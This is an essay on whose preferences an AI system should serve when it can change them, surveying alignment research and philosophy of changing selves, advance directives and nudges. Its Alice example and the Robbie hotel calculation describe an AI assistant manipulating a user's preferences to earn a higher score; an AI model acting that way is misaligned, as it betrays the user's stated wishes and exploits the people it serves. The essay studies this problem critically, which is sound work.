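# Whose preferences should an AI serve when it can change the person who holds them?

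## An AI that can change the preferences it is meant to serve

Alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence (AI) systems act as people want. Most of its methods treat a person's preferences as fixed. Engineers estimate what someone prefers, turn the estimate into a score, and train a system to score as highly as it can. But preferences change, and an AI system that talks with a person every day, or picks what that person reads, can help change them. It is then unclear whether the system should serve the person's earlier preferences, their current ones, or perhaps neither. Economists and philosophers argued about changing tastes long before anyone built such systems, and doctors face the same difficulty when a drug or a brain implant alters what a patient cares about.

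*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the problem with a short story about Alice, a woman with health problems. She asks her AI assistant to help her live more healthily and to refuse any requests for unhealthy food she may later make. Some time afterwards, she asks it to forget that instruction and help her order fast food.

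Alice's assistant was trained with rewards for her future satisfaction. It learned that soothing her worries about her health satisfies her more than repeatedly encouraging her to eat well, so it soothes her and supports her eating fast food. Alice ends up genuinely content and approves of what the assistant did, but the Alice who made the first request would be horrified by the outcome.

### Why "satisfy her preferences" gives no answer

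Telling the assistant to satisfy Alice's preferences is incomplete guidance if its actions can change them. To follow the instruction, the assistant would compare its possible actions by how well each one does on her ranking of outcomes, which only works if the ranking stays the same while the assistant acts. Alice's ranking changed, so the soothing was a betrayal by the ranking she started with and a kindness by the one she ended with. Economists call a preference like her later one endogenous, meaning that it is a product of the choice it is then used to judge.

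Carroll and colleagues compare this with disagreement between people, which is already hard to resolve. An assistant that cooks for two flatmates has to find a compromise between them, but it cannot turn one flatmate into the other. Alice's assistant can do something close to that, because how it treats her also determines which preferences she will have when she gives her opinion.

Knowing Alice better would not solve the assistant's problem. Carroll and colleagues assume in their analysis that the AI knows all the preferences a person could come to have and how each of its actions would move the person from one set to another. Such an assistant would know that Alice now puts her health first, that she would put fast food and peace of mind first if soothed, and how to move her from the first ranking to the second, but none of this determines which ranking it should serve.

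A more technical version of the same hope is to include Alice's state of mind in the AI's description of the world, then use one fixed rule whose scores depend on it. Fast food would score badly while she is worried and well once she is relaxed. The rule stays the same, but Carroll and colleagues argue that someone still has to decide which state of mind to use when scoring each moment. Using the state Alice is in at that moment is one such choice, and it means that changing her preferences early can lead to much higher scores later. If the designer doesn't choose, the question of which preferences the AI should serve remains unanswered.

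Watching Alice more closely has limits, because her order of fries may show what she wants or a lapse from it. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, cite a formal result by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann that an observer cannot work out both how rational a person is and what the person prefers from behaviour alone. The observer has to add assumptions about what would be reasonable to want, and the dispute over Alice began with those assumptions.

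### Preferences, beliefs and memories

A preference, in the broad sense used here, is a ranking of outcomes by how much a person wants them. The term covers both passing desires and lasting values. Franklin and colleagues distinguish mental states about how the world ought to be, which include preferences, from mental states about how the world is, which include beliefs. A memory is what a person retains of past experience, often with a feeling attached.

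Changing a person's beliefs, values or memories can change what they choose. Suppose an assistant falsely tells Alice that her latest blood test came back clean. She cares about her health as much as ever, but she orders a burger because she thinks it will do no harm. Suppose instead that the assistant leaves her beliefs about the facts unchanged but, over months of conversation, brings her to care less about her health. She orders the same burger. Or suppose a drug dulls her memory of the frightening night in hospital that made her want to change. She can still read about that night in her medical records, and she believes every word, but she no longer feels the fear that kept her away from fast food, so she orders the burger.

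A changed preference is harder to undo than a false belief because there may be no error left to correct. The misinformed Alice cancels the order once she is told the truth, but the Alice who has stopped caring may shrug even when told exactly what happened to her. Memory loss doesn't fit neatly into either case, since it can remove both information and the feeling that made it matter. Franklin and colleagues count memory among the skills that shape what people come to prefer, on the grounds that people tend to like activities they find easier.

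Real systems have trouble telling a person's preferences apart from other influences on their behaviour. Carroll and colleagues note that methods that learn preferences from behaviour also pick up moods, cravings and mistakes, so a program watching a weak chess player might conclude that the player is trying to lose. Carroll and colleagues therefore use the term "cognitive state" for everything that affects how a person evaluates an outcome. Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, track beliefs and preferences separately, though they accept that an AI can observe neither directly. Separate tracking helps, but someone still has to decide, as a value judgement, that the AI must not raise its score by making a person's beliefs worse.

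Alice's second-order preferences, as philosophers call preferences about which preferences to have, also matter. When she made her opening request, she expected to crave fast food and did not want to give in to the craving. Franklin and colleagues add a related kind, preferences about *how* one's preferences form. For example, someone might not mind losing a taste for salad over twenty years of ordinary living, but mind very much if an assistant caused the loss because people who like salad were harder to please.

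### Three routes of influence

Influence here means any effect, good or bad, that an AI or a treatment has on how a person's beliefs, preferences or memories develop. An AI or a treatment can influence a person in roughly three ways.

The most familiar way for an AI to change a person's preferences is through argument and persuasion. The AI says something, which may be a sound reason, flattery or a lie, and the person takes it in and responds.

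A system can also control what a person sees. A social media feed can influence people without arguing for anything, because it selects and orders the items they reason about. Behavioural scientists call the surroundings in which people choose their "choice architecture". Franklin and colleagues treat it as one of the main things that shape preference, partly because it shapes behaviour and people often come to like what they already do. Kanwal and Tran point to a Facebook experiment on 689,003 users, in which changing the mix of items in people's feeds shifted the emotions they expressed. This shift required no persuasion, though expressed emotions are not the same as settled preferences.

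The third route is to act directly on the brain, as drugs and deep brain stimulation do. In deep brain stimulation, surgeons implant electrodes, and doctors can later adjust the current or switch it off. A patient's desires may change under either treatment without any new reason or information.

Manipulation, which is roughly influence that bypasses or exploits a person's reasoning, can happen by any of these three routes, though philosophers dispute where exactly it starts. A person can examine an argument, has a harder time examining a selection made out of sight, and cannot examine an electric current at all. But this difference does not rank the routes from most to least acceptable, because a skilled liar uses argument, a good teacher controls what pupils read, and a patient may ask for an electrode after months of thought and be glad of it.

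### How the problem entered AI research

Early AI researchers took their idea of intelligence from economics and philosophy, where an intelligent agent is one that acts to achieve its objectives. The designer supplied the objective and the machine pursued it. In 1998 the computer scientist Stuart Russell, of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed that a machine could instead observe behaviour and infer the objective behind it. This was a large change, but the objective was still fixed, and the machine's task was to find it.

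Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) built a general proposal on this idea. Machines should aim only at realising human preferences, should start out uncertain what those preferences are, and should learn about them from human behaviour. The uncertainty can give a machine a reason to ask before it acts, as an example in Quanta Magazine's *Artificial Intelligence Will Do What We Ask. That's a Problem* (2020) shows. A robot called Robbie is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel room for Harriet. Robbie estimates that the room is worth somewhere between −40 and +60 to her, with an average of +10, while doing nothing is worth 0. Robbie can also ask her first, and does so because Harriet will turn the room down if she would dislike it. If every value in the range is equally likely, this makes asking worth 18 on average.

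The calculation assumes that Harriet's taste in hotels doesn't change. Suppose Robbie could first persuade her to love expensive rooms, so that the booking is certain to be worth +60 to her. Persuading her is then worth 60, compared with 18 for asking her, if we judge the result by the preferences she ends up with. Uncertainty about what she wants gives the robot a reason to consult her, but no reason to avoid changing what she wants.

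Russell's *Human Compatible* warns of this problem in the algorithms that choose items for social media feeds, which companies usually design to maximise clicks. Russell argues that such an algorithm does better to "change the user's preferences so that they become more predictable" than just to learn what users like, and that people with extreme political views are easier to predict. Russell's later chapter *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control* lists the fact that human preferences can change among the open problems for the whole approach. The philosophical question is how to decide on behalf of someone whose preferences change, and the practical question is how to make sure AI systems have no incentive to change people's preferences "in order to make them easier to satisfy".

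A 2021 post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Is there evidence that recommender systems are changing users' preferences?*, doubted that feeds were already able to do this, though it granted that a sufficiently sophisticated system would. It argued that making people more predictable is difficult, and that any gain from it might be negligible compared with the gain from showing people what they already like. The post also distinguished preferences from beliefs. A viewer who discovers a new channel and keeps watching it has learned that the channel exists, but may still want the same things from a video. A commenter replied that Facebook had experimented with a method for managing notifications that could plan ahead to some extent, which would at least in theory create the incentive Russell described. The post's objection is fair against Russell's account of what feeds had already done, but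 it does not refute the warning about incentives.

*The problem of behaviour and preference manipulation in AI systems* (Ashton and Franklin, 2022) starts from Russell's passage on feeds. In the same year, Franklin and colleagues called for a research field, "Preference Science", drawing on psychology, economics, computer science, philosophy and law. Specialists in behaviour change had defended their work by saying that they only influence behaviour and force no one's choice, while defenders of AI personalisation had said that it lets a platform learn about its customers and improve their experience. Franklin and colleagues replied that behaviour feeds back into preference, so changing people's behaviour tends to change their preferences too. They wanted researchers to distinguish preference change in general from permissible preference change and from manipulation, and they considered it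 futile to build an AI around human preferences while ignoring that the AI can alter them. Carroll and colleagues later formulated the problem mathematically, but as recently as January 2026, Kanwal and Tran wrote that most approaches to alignment still treat preferences as fixed.

### Why an AI cannot simply leave people as they are

Banning AI from changing people would be unworkable, even though changing them is risky. A tutor fails if its pupils don't change, and much the same is true of a therapy chatbot. Carroll and colleagues observe that influence may be the main thing such products offer. Plain information can also change what people want. If Alice asks what her blood pressure reading means and the assistant tells her, she may well want to eat differently.

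Even the wording of an answer can influence a person's preferences. Kanwal and Tran cite classic experiments in which people viewed a medical treatment more favorably when told its survival rate than when told its death rate, although the two figures carried the same information. An assistant has to phrase the information one way or the other. Kanwal and Tran call preventing all influence "an implausible goal".

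Staying silent doesn't avoid the problem either. An AI has influenced Alice if she developed differently than she would have had it done nothing, but it is often hard to say what doing nothing would have meant for a system she already relies on. An assistant that tried to hold her preferences steady against every outside pressure would influence her a great deal, since people left to themselves do change their minds.

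None of this excuses Alice's assistant. Some influence is unavoidable, but that does not make every kind acceptable, just as indoctrination is wrong even though no schoolteacher can be perfectly neutral. An AI that changes people in the course of helping them also differs from one whose training rewards it for changing them. The designer needs a way to tell good influence from bad, and that requires a view about whose judgement counts.

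### Six positions

One view is that the AI should serve the person as they were before it began to change them, so Alice's assistant should have kept to her original request. The opposite view gives authority to the person after the change, since the contented Alice has to live with the result. A third view gives every past and future self a share in the decision and looks for a course that does reasonably well by all of them. A fourth would have the AI serve what Alice would want if she reflected calmly, with good information and enough time, whether or not she ever does. A fifth judges the change by how it came about, so the same taste for fast food could be acceptable if she had reasoned her way to it and unacceptable if the assistant lulled her into it. Finally, some philosophers doubt that preferences are the right target at all, and their number is growing, according to Li (2026) in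 *Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment*. On this sixth view, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) supports, the assistant should put something else ahead of what Alice prefers at any time, such as her welfare, her rights or the options still open to her.

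## Serving the person as they were before the change

On one view of Alice's case, her assistant should have done what she first asked. She set it to work, so its success depends on what she wanted then.

The main argument for this view is that consent authorises a change only if it comes first. A surgeon can't operate without asking and then justify it by the patient's gratitude, however certain that gratitude is. When the change is to what a person wants, only the person as they are beforehand, who doesn't yet want the new things, can consent in time.

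Later approval is also weak evidence that the change was good, because the influence may have produced the approval too. In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) imagines a government that uses subliminal messages and emotional blackmail on someone dead set against adopting a child. The target gives in, comes to love the child, and is glad of the campaign when the government's methods come to light, but only the initial refusal was formed without the government's influence.

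Earlier preferences have causes too. Alice may want to eat well because of a doctor's warning or a magazine article. But her assistant did not cause that wish, so it cannot have shaped the wish to make its own job easier.

Counting only earlier preferences also seems to remove an AI's motive for changing people. Robbie, the hotel-booking robot, scored higher by persuading Harriet to love expensive rooms than by asking her, but only because the score was based on her later tastes. If it were based on her original tastes, persuading her and then booking would score only 10 on average, because a room she would have disliked would still count against Robbie. Asking would still score 18, so Robbie would ask. However, an AI scored only on someone's original preferences may have a reason to stop them from outgrowing those preferences.

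### Binding yourself in advance

In Homer's *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. Ethicists call an arrangement like this a Ulysses contract, and Alice made one with her assistant.

In an everyday example from Pettigrew, someone who has worked all morning wants at 1:00 pm to spend five minutes on social media. She knows that once she logs on she will want thirty. By 1:31 she will have logged off either way, and her original preference will have returned.

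| Time | Her ranking if she logs on | Her ranking if she stays off |
|---|---|---|
| 1:00 pm | 5 minutes, then none, then 30 minutes | 5 minutes, then none, then 30 minutes |
| 1:05 pm | 30 minutes, then 5 minutes, then none | 5 minutes, then none, then 30 minutes |
| 1:31 pm | 5 minutes, then none, then 30 minutes | 5 minutes, then none, then 30 minutes |

If she does what she most wants at each moment, she logs on at 1:00 and stays on at 1:05. She ends up spending thirty minutes online, the outcome she ranks last both before and after.

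She can avoid this by predicting her own behaviour and not logging on, which decision theorists call sophisticated choice, but that gets her only her second-best outcome. She can do better by installing an app at 12:59 that logs her off after five minutes. The app works like Ulysses' ropes, and she gets the five minutes she wanted, minus any money or effort the app takes.

Under resolute choice, which Pettigrew traces to the philosopher Edward McClennen, she doesn't need an app. At 1:00 she picks the plan she ranks best at that moment, which is to log on and then log off. At 1:05 she logs off, even though she would now rather stay. A milder rule would bind her only to plans that she ranks best at every moment they cover, but no such plan exists here.

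Pettigrew objects that resolute choice gives the earlier self far too much power, and sees no good reason to give "the dead hand of the past" so much control. If someone adopted a plan for the rest of her life, she would have to follow it exactly, and it would be irrational for her to act on any preference she formed later.

Binding also has a drawback. Many philosophers hold that removing an option a person would have chosen reduces that person's autonomy, their power to run their own life. On that view, the woman at 12:59 is restricting the woman at 1:05. But if autonomy belongs to the whole person over time, she is only planning her own afternoon. Pettigrew raises this problem without solving it.

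Most of us side with the woman at 1:00, probably because she wants the same thing at 1:31 rather than because she comes first. She wants thirty minutes only while she is logged on, and she disapproves of that wish before and after. If logging on instead turned her permanently into someone who loved long afternoons online, she would have no regrets at 1:31, and we would need another reason to favor her ranking at 1:00. Alice's case is like this second one, because she ends up content and stays that way.

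### Margo and her directive

Advance directives apply the same idea to permanent changes. In a directive, a person who can still make medical decisions writes instructions for their care in case they lose that ability. The best-known test case is Margo, a woman with Alzheimer's disease. Sergeant (2024), in *The problem of value change*, recounts that Margo listened to the same songs repeatedly and could not remember her carers' names. She also enjoyed reading and painting, and the man who first described her thought she was one of the happiest people he had ever known.

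The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin imagined that, years before her illness, Margo had said she would not want doctors to extend her life if she developed dementia. If she now has a condition that doctors could easily treat, should they let her die?

Dworkin thought that her earlier decision should stand. One reason to respect choices we think unwise is that people usually know their own interests best. Dworkin (1986), in *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, found this inadequate, because we let people smoke even when they themselves think it is bad for them. Dworkin argued instead that we respect such choices because autonomy lets people shape a whole life around their own values, including how it ends. Someone with serious dementia can no longer do this, so her present wishes cannot cancel what she decided when she could. Dworkin called this right to decide ahead "precedent autonomy".

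To test the idea, Dworkin imagined a Jehovah's Witness who signs a document refusing blood transfusions even if he later asks for one. After an accident, he needs a transfusion and pleads for it. Dworkin argued that if the man is in his right mind, the doctors should give him the blood, because his plea is a fresh exercise of autonomy. If the accident has also deranged him, his plea does not cancel the document. Dworkin accepted that the same reasoning applies to a patient with dementia who begs for life-saving treatment she once refused, though he called the consequences "austere". Doctors might still treat her out of humanity, but they would be violating her autonomy.

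The legal scholar Rebecca Dresser (1995), in *Dworkin on Dementia*, replied that when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives, doctors should sometimes disregard directives that would hasten death. *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, describes an argument Dresser made in 1986. Applied to Margo, the argument is that a decision can affect only her present and future. If her old interests went unfulfilled, that is unfortunate, but nobody can fulfil them now.

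In *Dementia, Disability, and Advance Medical Directives*, Dresser (2018) also doubts that people know what they are refusing. She cites psychological research showing that people often overestimate how much illness or injury would harm their well-being. Many patients with dementia adapt to a life very different from the one they used to value, so Margo's directive may rest on a mistake about what her life would be like.

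Dworkin's *Life's Dominion* (1993) answers the point about the past by distinguishing "experiential" interests in having enjoyable experiences from "critical" interests in having the things one values come about. An adult who has stopped enjoying dolls gains nothing from a doll she wanted as a child. But a sailor who loved his wooden boat has a critical interest in its survival, and his friends can preserve it for his sake even after he dies. Margo's wish to avoid what she saw as the indignity of dementia was a critical interest, so doctors can still act on it.

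This also weakens Dresser's point about prediction. Margo could have predicted her contentment perfectly and still refused it. *On the Authority of Advance Euthanasia Directives for People with Severe Dementia* (Wijsbek and Nys, 2022) quotes the philosopher Govert den Hartogh, for whom the prospect of ending up happy watching the *Teletubbies* would be the culmination of the horror.

Wijsbek and Nys also describe the real case of a retired teacher in the Netherlands, whom they call Mrs Cornel. Her mother had spent twelve years in an institution with dementia. When doctors diagnosed Mrs Cornel with Alzheimer's in 2012, she wrote a directive asking for euthanasia once she could no longer live at home with her husband. In 2015 she renewed it, but now asked for euthanasia "when I deem the time is right". By 2016 she was in a nursing home and could not recognise herself in a mirror. She told staff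 about twenty times a day that she wanted to die, but when the doctor, Marinou Arends, asked three times whether to help her die, she never said yes. Arends put a sedative in her coffee without telling her, then ended her life.

Prosecutors took Arends to court in 2019. A district court acquitted her, and the Dutch Supreme Court upheld the acquittal in April 2020. The ruling confirmed that a directive can stand in for a request the patient can no longer make. It did not settle Margo's case, because everyone who assessed Mrs Cornel agreed that she was suffering unbearably, whereas Margo was happy.

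Another dispute is whether Margo has really changed her mind. Wijsbek and Nys argue that someone who starts using a wheelchair can reflect on and revise their values, but that severe dementia destroys the abilities needed to do this. They think the patient has lost sight of her old values without ever rejecting them. The bioethicist Karin Jongsma similarly distinguishes choosing new values from losing old ones, and gives lost values priority over whatever the disease leaves behind.

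Sergeant replies that nobody chooses most of their values. We absorb them from parents, schools and chance meetings, and other people respect them because we affirm them as our own. Sergeant imagines Carl, who asks his doctor not to prolong his life if he stops recognising his family, because he once watched this happen to his grandmother. A car crash erases his memory of her illness. When his doctor reminds him of the request, he no longer agrees with it. Carl did not choose this change, but it seems clear that his doctor should follow his new wishes.

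Unlike Carl, however, Margo may not be able to reason about her care. The philosopher Agnieszka Jaworska therefore asks whether a patient can still value things, even if she needs help to act on her values. One of her examples is a patient who cannot name the day of the week but wants to volunteer for research because she believes in helping others. Such a patient has current values that a surrogate could help her act on. Jaworska also doubts that some years of dementia can do much damage to an otherwise successful life. *Eudaimonia and well-being* (Byers 2020) likewise challenges the idea that dementia retroactively spoils what a person valued before.

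Jaworska and Sergeant are more convincing about patients who still value things, and Dworkin's case is strongest for those who no longer can. Either way, precedent autonomy applies only after a person has lost the capacity to run her own life, and Alice has not lost hers. If she is thinking clearly when she asks for a burger, she is like the Witness who changes his mind in hospital, and Dworkin's argument does not entitle the assistant to refuse her.

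### Choosing a life you cannot yet judge

Dresser worries that people predict their future lives badly. L. A. Paul's *Transformative Experience* (2014) argues that, for some changes, they cannot predict them at all. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Transformative Experience* explains, an experience is transformative in Paul's sense if it teaches a person what something is like, which they could learn only by having the experience, and also changes their core preferences. Paul's book opens by asking the reader to imagine becoming a vampire. A human cannot know what that is like, and a new vampire would care about different things.

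The claim about knowledge builds on Frank Jackson's story of Mary, a scientist who has spent her life studying the physics of colour in a black-and-white room. She does not know what red looks like until she sees it, however much she reads. Paul's main everyday example is having a first child.

In Pettigrew's version of the parenthood choice, someone is deciding whether to adopt. She has a close group of friends and spends many evenings helping to run a club for disabled adults. She prefers this life to the one she would lead as a parent, but she knows that if she adopted, she would come to prefer being a parent. Under standard decision theory, she should score each outcome by how much she values it, weight each score by the outcome's probability, and choose the option with the higher total. Her table of scores, on a scale from 0 to 10, might begin like this.

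| | Value by her preferences now | Value by the preferences she would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | ? | ? |
| Don't adopt | 7 | ? |

She can fill in only one of the four cells. She knows her present life and gives it a 7 by her current standards. She doesn't know what parenthood is like, so on Paul's account she can't say how good it would be even by those standards. The right-hand column is empty because she doesn't know exactly what her new standards would be.

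If the earlier self has full authority, she can ignore the right-hand column. The question mark on the left still matters, because she had no well-founded ranking on this question for an assistant serving her earlier preferences to follow.

The woman cannot judge what parenthood would be like, but Paul argues that she can decide by asking whether she wants to find out what it is like and who she would become. Paul calls this choosing for the sake of revelation. It is rational for her to adopt if she values the discovery for its own sake, and to decline if she would rather not make it. This leaves the choice with her earlier self, because it depends on what she wants before the change.

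But curiosity seems a weak reason to become a parent. *Transformative Experience* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that it leaves out any concern for the child. It also gives little help to someone choosing between two transformative lives, say parenthood and a religious order, since both would reveal something new. *Choosing to be changed* proposes also considering the chooser's "practical identity", meaning the values, roles and commitments she endorses. Its example is Julia, a doctor in a small English town who is thinking of working in a hospital in war-torn Syria. She can't imagine what the work would be like or how it would change her. But she values being a doctor and wants to help people in need, which gives her a reason to go whatever the experience is like.

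Julia's case shows that the earlier self can have good reasons even when it cannot predict the experience. The woman considering adoption could reason the same way from her commitment to her friends or to children who need homes. If both commitments matter to her, she still has to weigh them against each other, but this is an ordinary difficulty.

### Filling in the question marks

Another response is that a person has more to base her decision on than Paul suggests. Pettigrew argued in 2015 that decision theory can treat a person's future values as one more thing she is unsure about. She does not need to know how much she will value parenthood if she can assign probabilities to the possibilities.

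Suppose she talks to parents who were once much like her. She concludes that she has a 60 per cent chance of coming to rate parenthood at 9 and her old life at 4, and a 40 per cent chance of coming to rate parenthood at 3 and her old life at 8. In the right-hand column, adopting is worth (0.6 × 9) + (0.4 × 3) = 6.6, and not adopting is worth (0.6 × 4) + (0.4 × 8) = 5.6. By her present standards, she thinks parenthood is equally likely to be worth 3 or 5, which averages to 4. These illustrative numbers complete the table.

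| | Value by her preferences now | Value by the preferences she would have as a parent |
|---|---|---|
| Adopt | 4 | 6.6 |
| Don't adopt | 7 | 5.6 |

Staying childless now scores higher in the left-hand column, and adopting scores higher in the right-hand one. Pettigrew's method deals with her ignorance but does not settle which column she should use. To settle that, Pettigrew proposes taking a weighted average of her different selves' preferences, so her earlier self no longer has sole authority.

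Testimony is the obvious source for the probabilities. Tom Dougherty, Sophie Horowitz and Paulina Sliwa imagine a mystery box. Everyone who looks inside has a good experience, but no one can describe it. You can sensibly decide to look without any idea of what you will see, so you can know whether an experience is good without knowing what it is like. Wijsbek and Nys make a similar point about dementia. People can talk to relatives in the early stages and watch how those in later stages behave, and Mrs Cornel had seen what happened to her mother.

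Testimony has limits, because the speaker may differ from the listener in ways that matter. In an example with invented figures, the philosopher Sarah Moss supposes that half of the people who give birth call it miraculous, but only 10 per cent of those who decline an epidural do. A woman who doesn't know whether she will have an epidural cannot assume that she has a 50 per cent chance of finding the birth miraculous. With parenthood or dementia, perhaps nobody knows which differences between people matter.

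Paul's objection to testimony concerns authenticity, not accuracy. A woman who adopts a child because other parents rate it highly is relying on their values instead of her own. Pereira, in *Transformative Experiences*, sets out three possible conclusions: nobody can make such a choice both rationally and authentically, the standard account of rational choice is wrong, or a choice can be authentic even if it rests on values the person doesn't yet endorse. Pettigrew accepts the third, arguing that relying on what you will value is different from copying what others value. That seems right, but it helps the later self more than the earlier one, because the woman would be choosing by values she doesn't yet hold.

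The economists George Stigler and Gary Becker proposed in 1977 that the conflict between her standards is only apparent. On their account, people's underlying preferences stay the same, and only the ways they can satisfy them change. Pettigrew illustrates this with someone who prefers a roller coaster to a steam train at twenty and the train at ninety. At both ages, the person wants whatever gives the most physical pleasure, but the roller coaster is no longer enjoyable in an older body. If all changes of preference were like this, an AI could serve the earlier and later selves at once.

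It is hard to say what the constant preference would be in the adoption case. Pettigrew asks what the woman wants throughout that makes her prefer being childless before and being a parent after. "A fulfilling life" fits both, but only because it is so vague. The problem is worse in Alice's case. If she wanted peace of mind all along, the assistant gave it to her, and her original request was just a poor way of getting it. Her earlier self would say that she wanted to be healthy and was trying to avoid sacrificing her health for peace of mind.

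### Wishes that lapse

Paul's objection concerns what a person can know before a change. Another objection is that old wishes stop mattering once the person no longer has them. The philosopher Richard Brandt imagined a six-year-old who wants to celebrate his fiftieth birthday by riding a roller coaster. By the time he turns fifty, he no longer wants to. It seems absurd to say that he should go for the boy's sake, no matter how much he once wanted to or for how long.

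Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) suggests part of an explanation, which is that some desires apply only as long as the person still has them. Someone who wants to go swimming tonight usually wants to go only if they still feel like it then. The boy's wish may have been like this, even if he would have denied it at six. Other desires have no such condition. Someone who wants a promise kept or an endangered forest saved wants it to happen whether or not they will still care. These desires don't obviously stop counting when the person no longer has them.

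Parfit also distinguished desires from ideals. Someone who comes to think an old ideal was mistaken can set it aside, as they would a belief that turned out to be false. This reasoning doesn't apply to a desire that has simply faded. It doesn't help Alice's assistant either. Alice stopped worrying because the assistant soothed her, not because she decided that her health mattered less.

Krister Bykvist's *Prudence for Changing Selves* (2006) considers someone who will prefer being single if she marries and being married if she stays single. Bykvist argues that what is prudent for you does not depend on how you would have felt about a life if you had never led it. This rules out the complaint that Alice would have hated her present life if the assistant had left her alone. It does not rule out her earlier complaint, because she actually objected to such a life when she made her request.

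Dworkin's distinction between kinds of interest fits these cases fairly well. The boy wanted a thrill, and he would not get one at fifty. Alice wanted her health, which can benefit her whether or not she still thinks about it. Philosophers disagree about how far to extend this reasoning. According to the encyclopedia's entry on transformative experience, most people give their past selves' preferences almost no weight. It lists David Boonin as one of the few who think past preferences matter, including those of people who have died.

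Brandt's example shows that an earlier wish needs more than the fact that a person once had it to carry authority. Some earlier wishes may still have authority, and the strongest candidates are considered judgements about how to live.

### What the earlier self can still claim

The person before the change could claim authority both over whether anyone may change her and over how she lives afterward. The second claim is weak if she can still reason after the change. Suppose Alice drifted away from healthy eating over several years, for reasons unrelated to her assistant. It would be overbearing for the assistant to keep refusing her lunch orders because of something she said years before.

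She has a much stronger claim to decide whether anyone may change her. Farbod Akhlaghi argues that we have a moral duty not to interfere when other people autonomously choose transformative experiences to discover who they will become. An AI that brings about such a change without asking makes the choice for them. Paul's point that people cannot foresee what their new life would be like does not justify this, because the AI's designers cannot foresee it for them either.

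People can also consent without full knowledge, as long as they understand how much they don't know. Mrs Cornel signed a form accepting that a doctor might act on her request even though she might have changed her mind if she had been fully conscious. Someone could similarly decide to take the risk of a course of therapy that may change what she cares about in ways she can't predict.

Dworkin's conditions also limit what an AI can do on behalf of a person's earlier self. Precedent autonomy requires that the person actually made a decision with the later circumstances in mind, not just that the decision would have suited her character. Alice's request meets this test because she foresaw the craving and said what to do about it. If the assistant had only guessed from her old shopping lists that she would want it to refuse her, precedent autonomy would not have given it the authority to do so.

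When Alice asked for fast food, the assistant had good reason to remind her of her instruction and to delay. Her craving would probably pass, like the wish for thirty minutes online, and she would be glad the assistant had refused. If she still wanted the food after having time to think, she would have the better claim to decide, as long as the assistant had not used the delay to influence her.

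## Serving the person as they are after the change

If Alice's assistant kept obeying her first request regardless of what she has wanted since, it would be serving a preference ranking that nobody now holds. On the view that gives authority to the later self, the assistant should serve the contented Alice, because she is the one who eats the dinners and lies awake or sleeps.

She may also know more than she used to. The woman considering adoption could not tell in advance how much she would value being a parent, and a year with the child would let her find out. Some changes of preference are corrections. A man who has stopped drinking often understands much better what the drinking did to his family.

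Giving earlier selves a veto would have odd results. Recovered addicts would need permission from their addicted selves, converts from their unbelieving selves, and most parents would have to justify themselves to who they were before having children. Most of these people would surely refuse. Pettigrew mentions people who value going their own way but join the police, knowing that recruits usually become more conformist. Few people think a sergeant with twenty years' service must live by the preferences they had as a recruit.

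### Better off, as judged by themselves

The best-known rule of this kind comes from public policy. In *Nudge* (2008), the economist Richard Thaler and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein defended nudges, which are small changes in how a choice is presented that steer people without taking any option away, such as listing healthy dishes first on a menu. To stop officials from imposing their own tastes, they proposed that nudges should "make choosers better off, as judged by themselves".

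The phrase does not specify when the choosers judge. In a 2019 draft, L. A. Paul and Sunstein took it to mean after the nudge. *Nudging for changing selves* (Pettigrew 2023) spells out the resulting test, under which a nudge was legitimate if the person would be glad of it afterwards, given all the relevant evidence, as much time as she needs and none of the usual lapses in reasoning. Nobody actually asks her under these conditions, so the official has to guess her answer. The question must also be about the nudge and not only its outcome, because someone who wants to make her own mistakes could enjoy her larger pension and still resent being steered.

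Removing her lapses requires deciding what counts as a lapse. In one of Pettigrew's examples, a worker pays £140 a month into a pension and the government nudges him towards £200. Without the nudge he would stay at £140, because he cares much less about himself in retirement than about himself today. If that is an error, the test removes it and he approves of the nudge, but if it is just how he weighs the parts of his life, it stays and he objects. Theorists disagree about which it is, so the official has to take a side before consulting the worker's judgement.

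Sunstein's *Better Off, As Judged By Themselves* (2017) sorts cases by what people wanted beforehand. Many people have a clear aim and need help reaching it. Luke has heart disease and means to take his pills but forgets, so his doctor sends him text messages. Others have trouble with self-control, like Ted, a smoker who wishes he had never started and quits when graphic warnings appear on the packets. Luke and Ted want the result both before and after the intervention, so it doesn't matter at which point they are asked.

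Researchers disagree about how many people are like Ted. Sunstein asked about 200 people online whether they had any issue of self-control, and 70 per cent said they did. The economist Robert Sugden noticed that the question began "Many people believe", which is itself a nudge. In *‘Better off, as judged by themselves’* (2017), Sugden suggests instead counting the people who restrain themselves when offered the means. One British betting firm gave its 2.7 million online users a "panic button" to lock their own accounts, and they locked about 3,000 a week, roughly one in 900.

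The test has a problem when the nudge produces the preference. Suppose a default rule puts Mary in a cheap health plan with limited cover, and she likes it. If the default had been an expensive plan with fuller cover, she would have liked that just as much. Thomas can't decide whether to have an operation, and whether he comes to want it depends on which dangers his doctor stresses. Mary and Thomas would each approve of the nudge whichever way it went.

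Sunstein concedes that the test cannot determine which option is better for them, and that someone has to ask directly which would do more for their welfare. The test still rules out some nudges, such as when a canteen moves the salad to the front and a customer eats it and dislikes it. But a nudger who reliably changes what people like will always pass. Sunstein admits this is not entirely comforting, and recalls the end of George Orwell's *1984*, where the broken hero loves Big Brother.

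### The grateful parent

The problem is harder to dismiss in Pettigrew's example of a parent who is grateful even though the government manipulated them into adopting. Pettigrew (2023) assigns illustrative numbers to how much such a person values being a parent and not being one, and adds a variant in which parenthood is a disappointment.

| | Child-free life, valued before | Parenthood, valued before | Child-free life, valued after adopting | Parenthood, valued after adopting |
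|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grateful parent | 12 | 8 | 4 | 128 |
| Disappointed parent | 120 | 128 | 8 | 12 |

The grateful parent now rates parenthood at 128 and the old life at 4, so the nudge easily passes a test based on the person's preferences after the change. But the government pushed this person towards parenthood, which they didn't want at the time, and counted on the push to change their mind.

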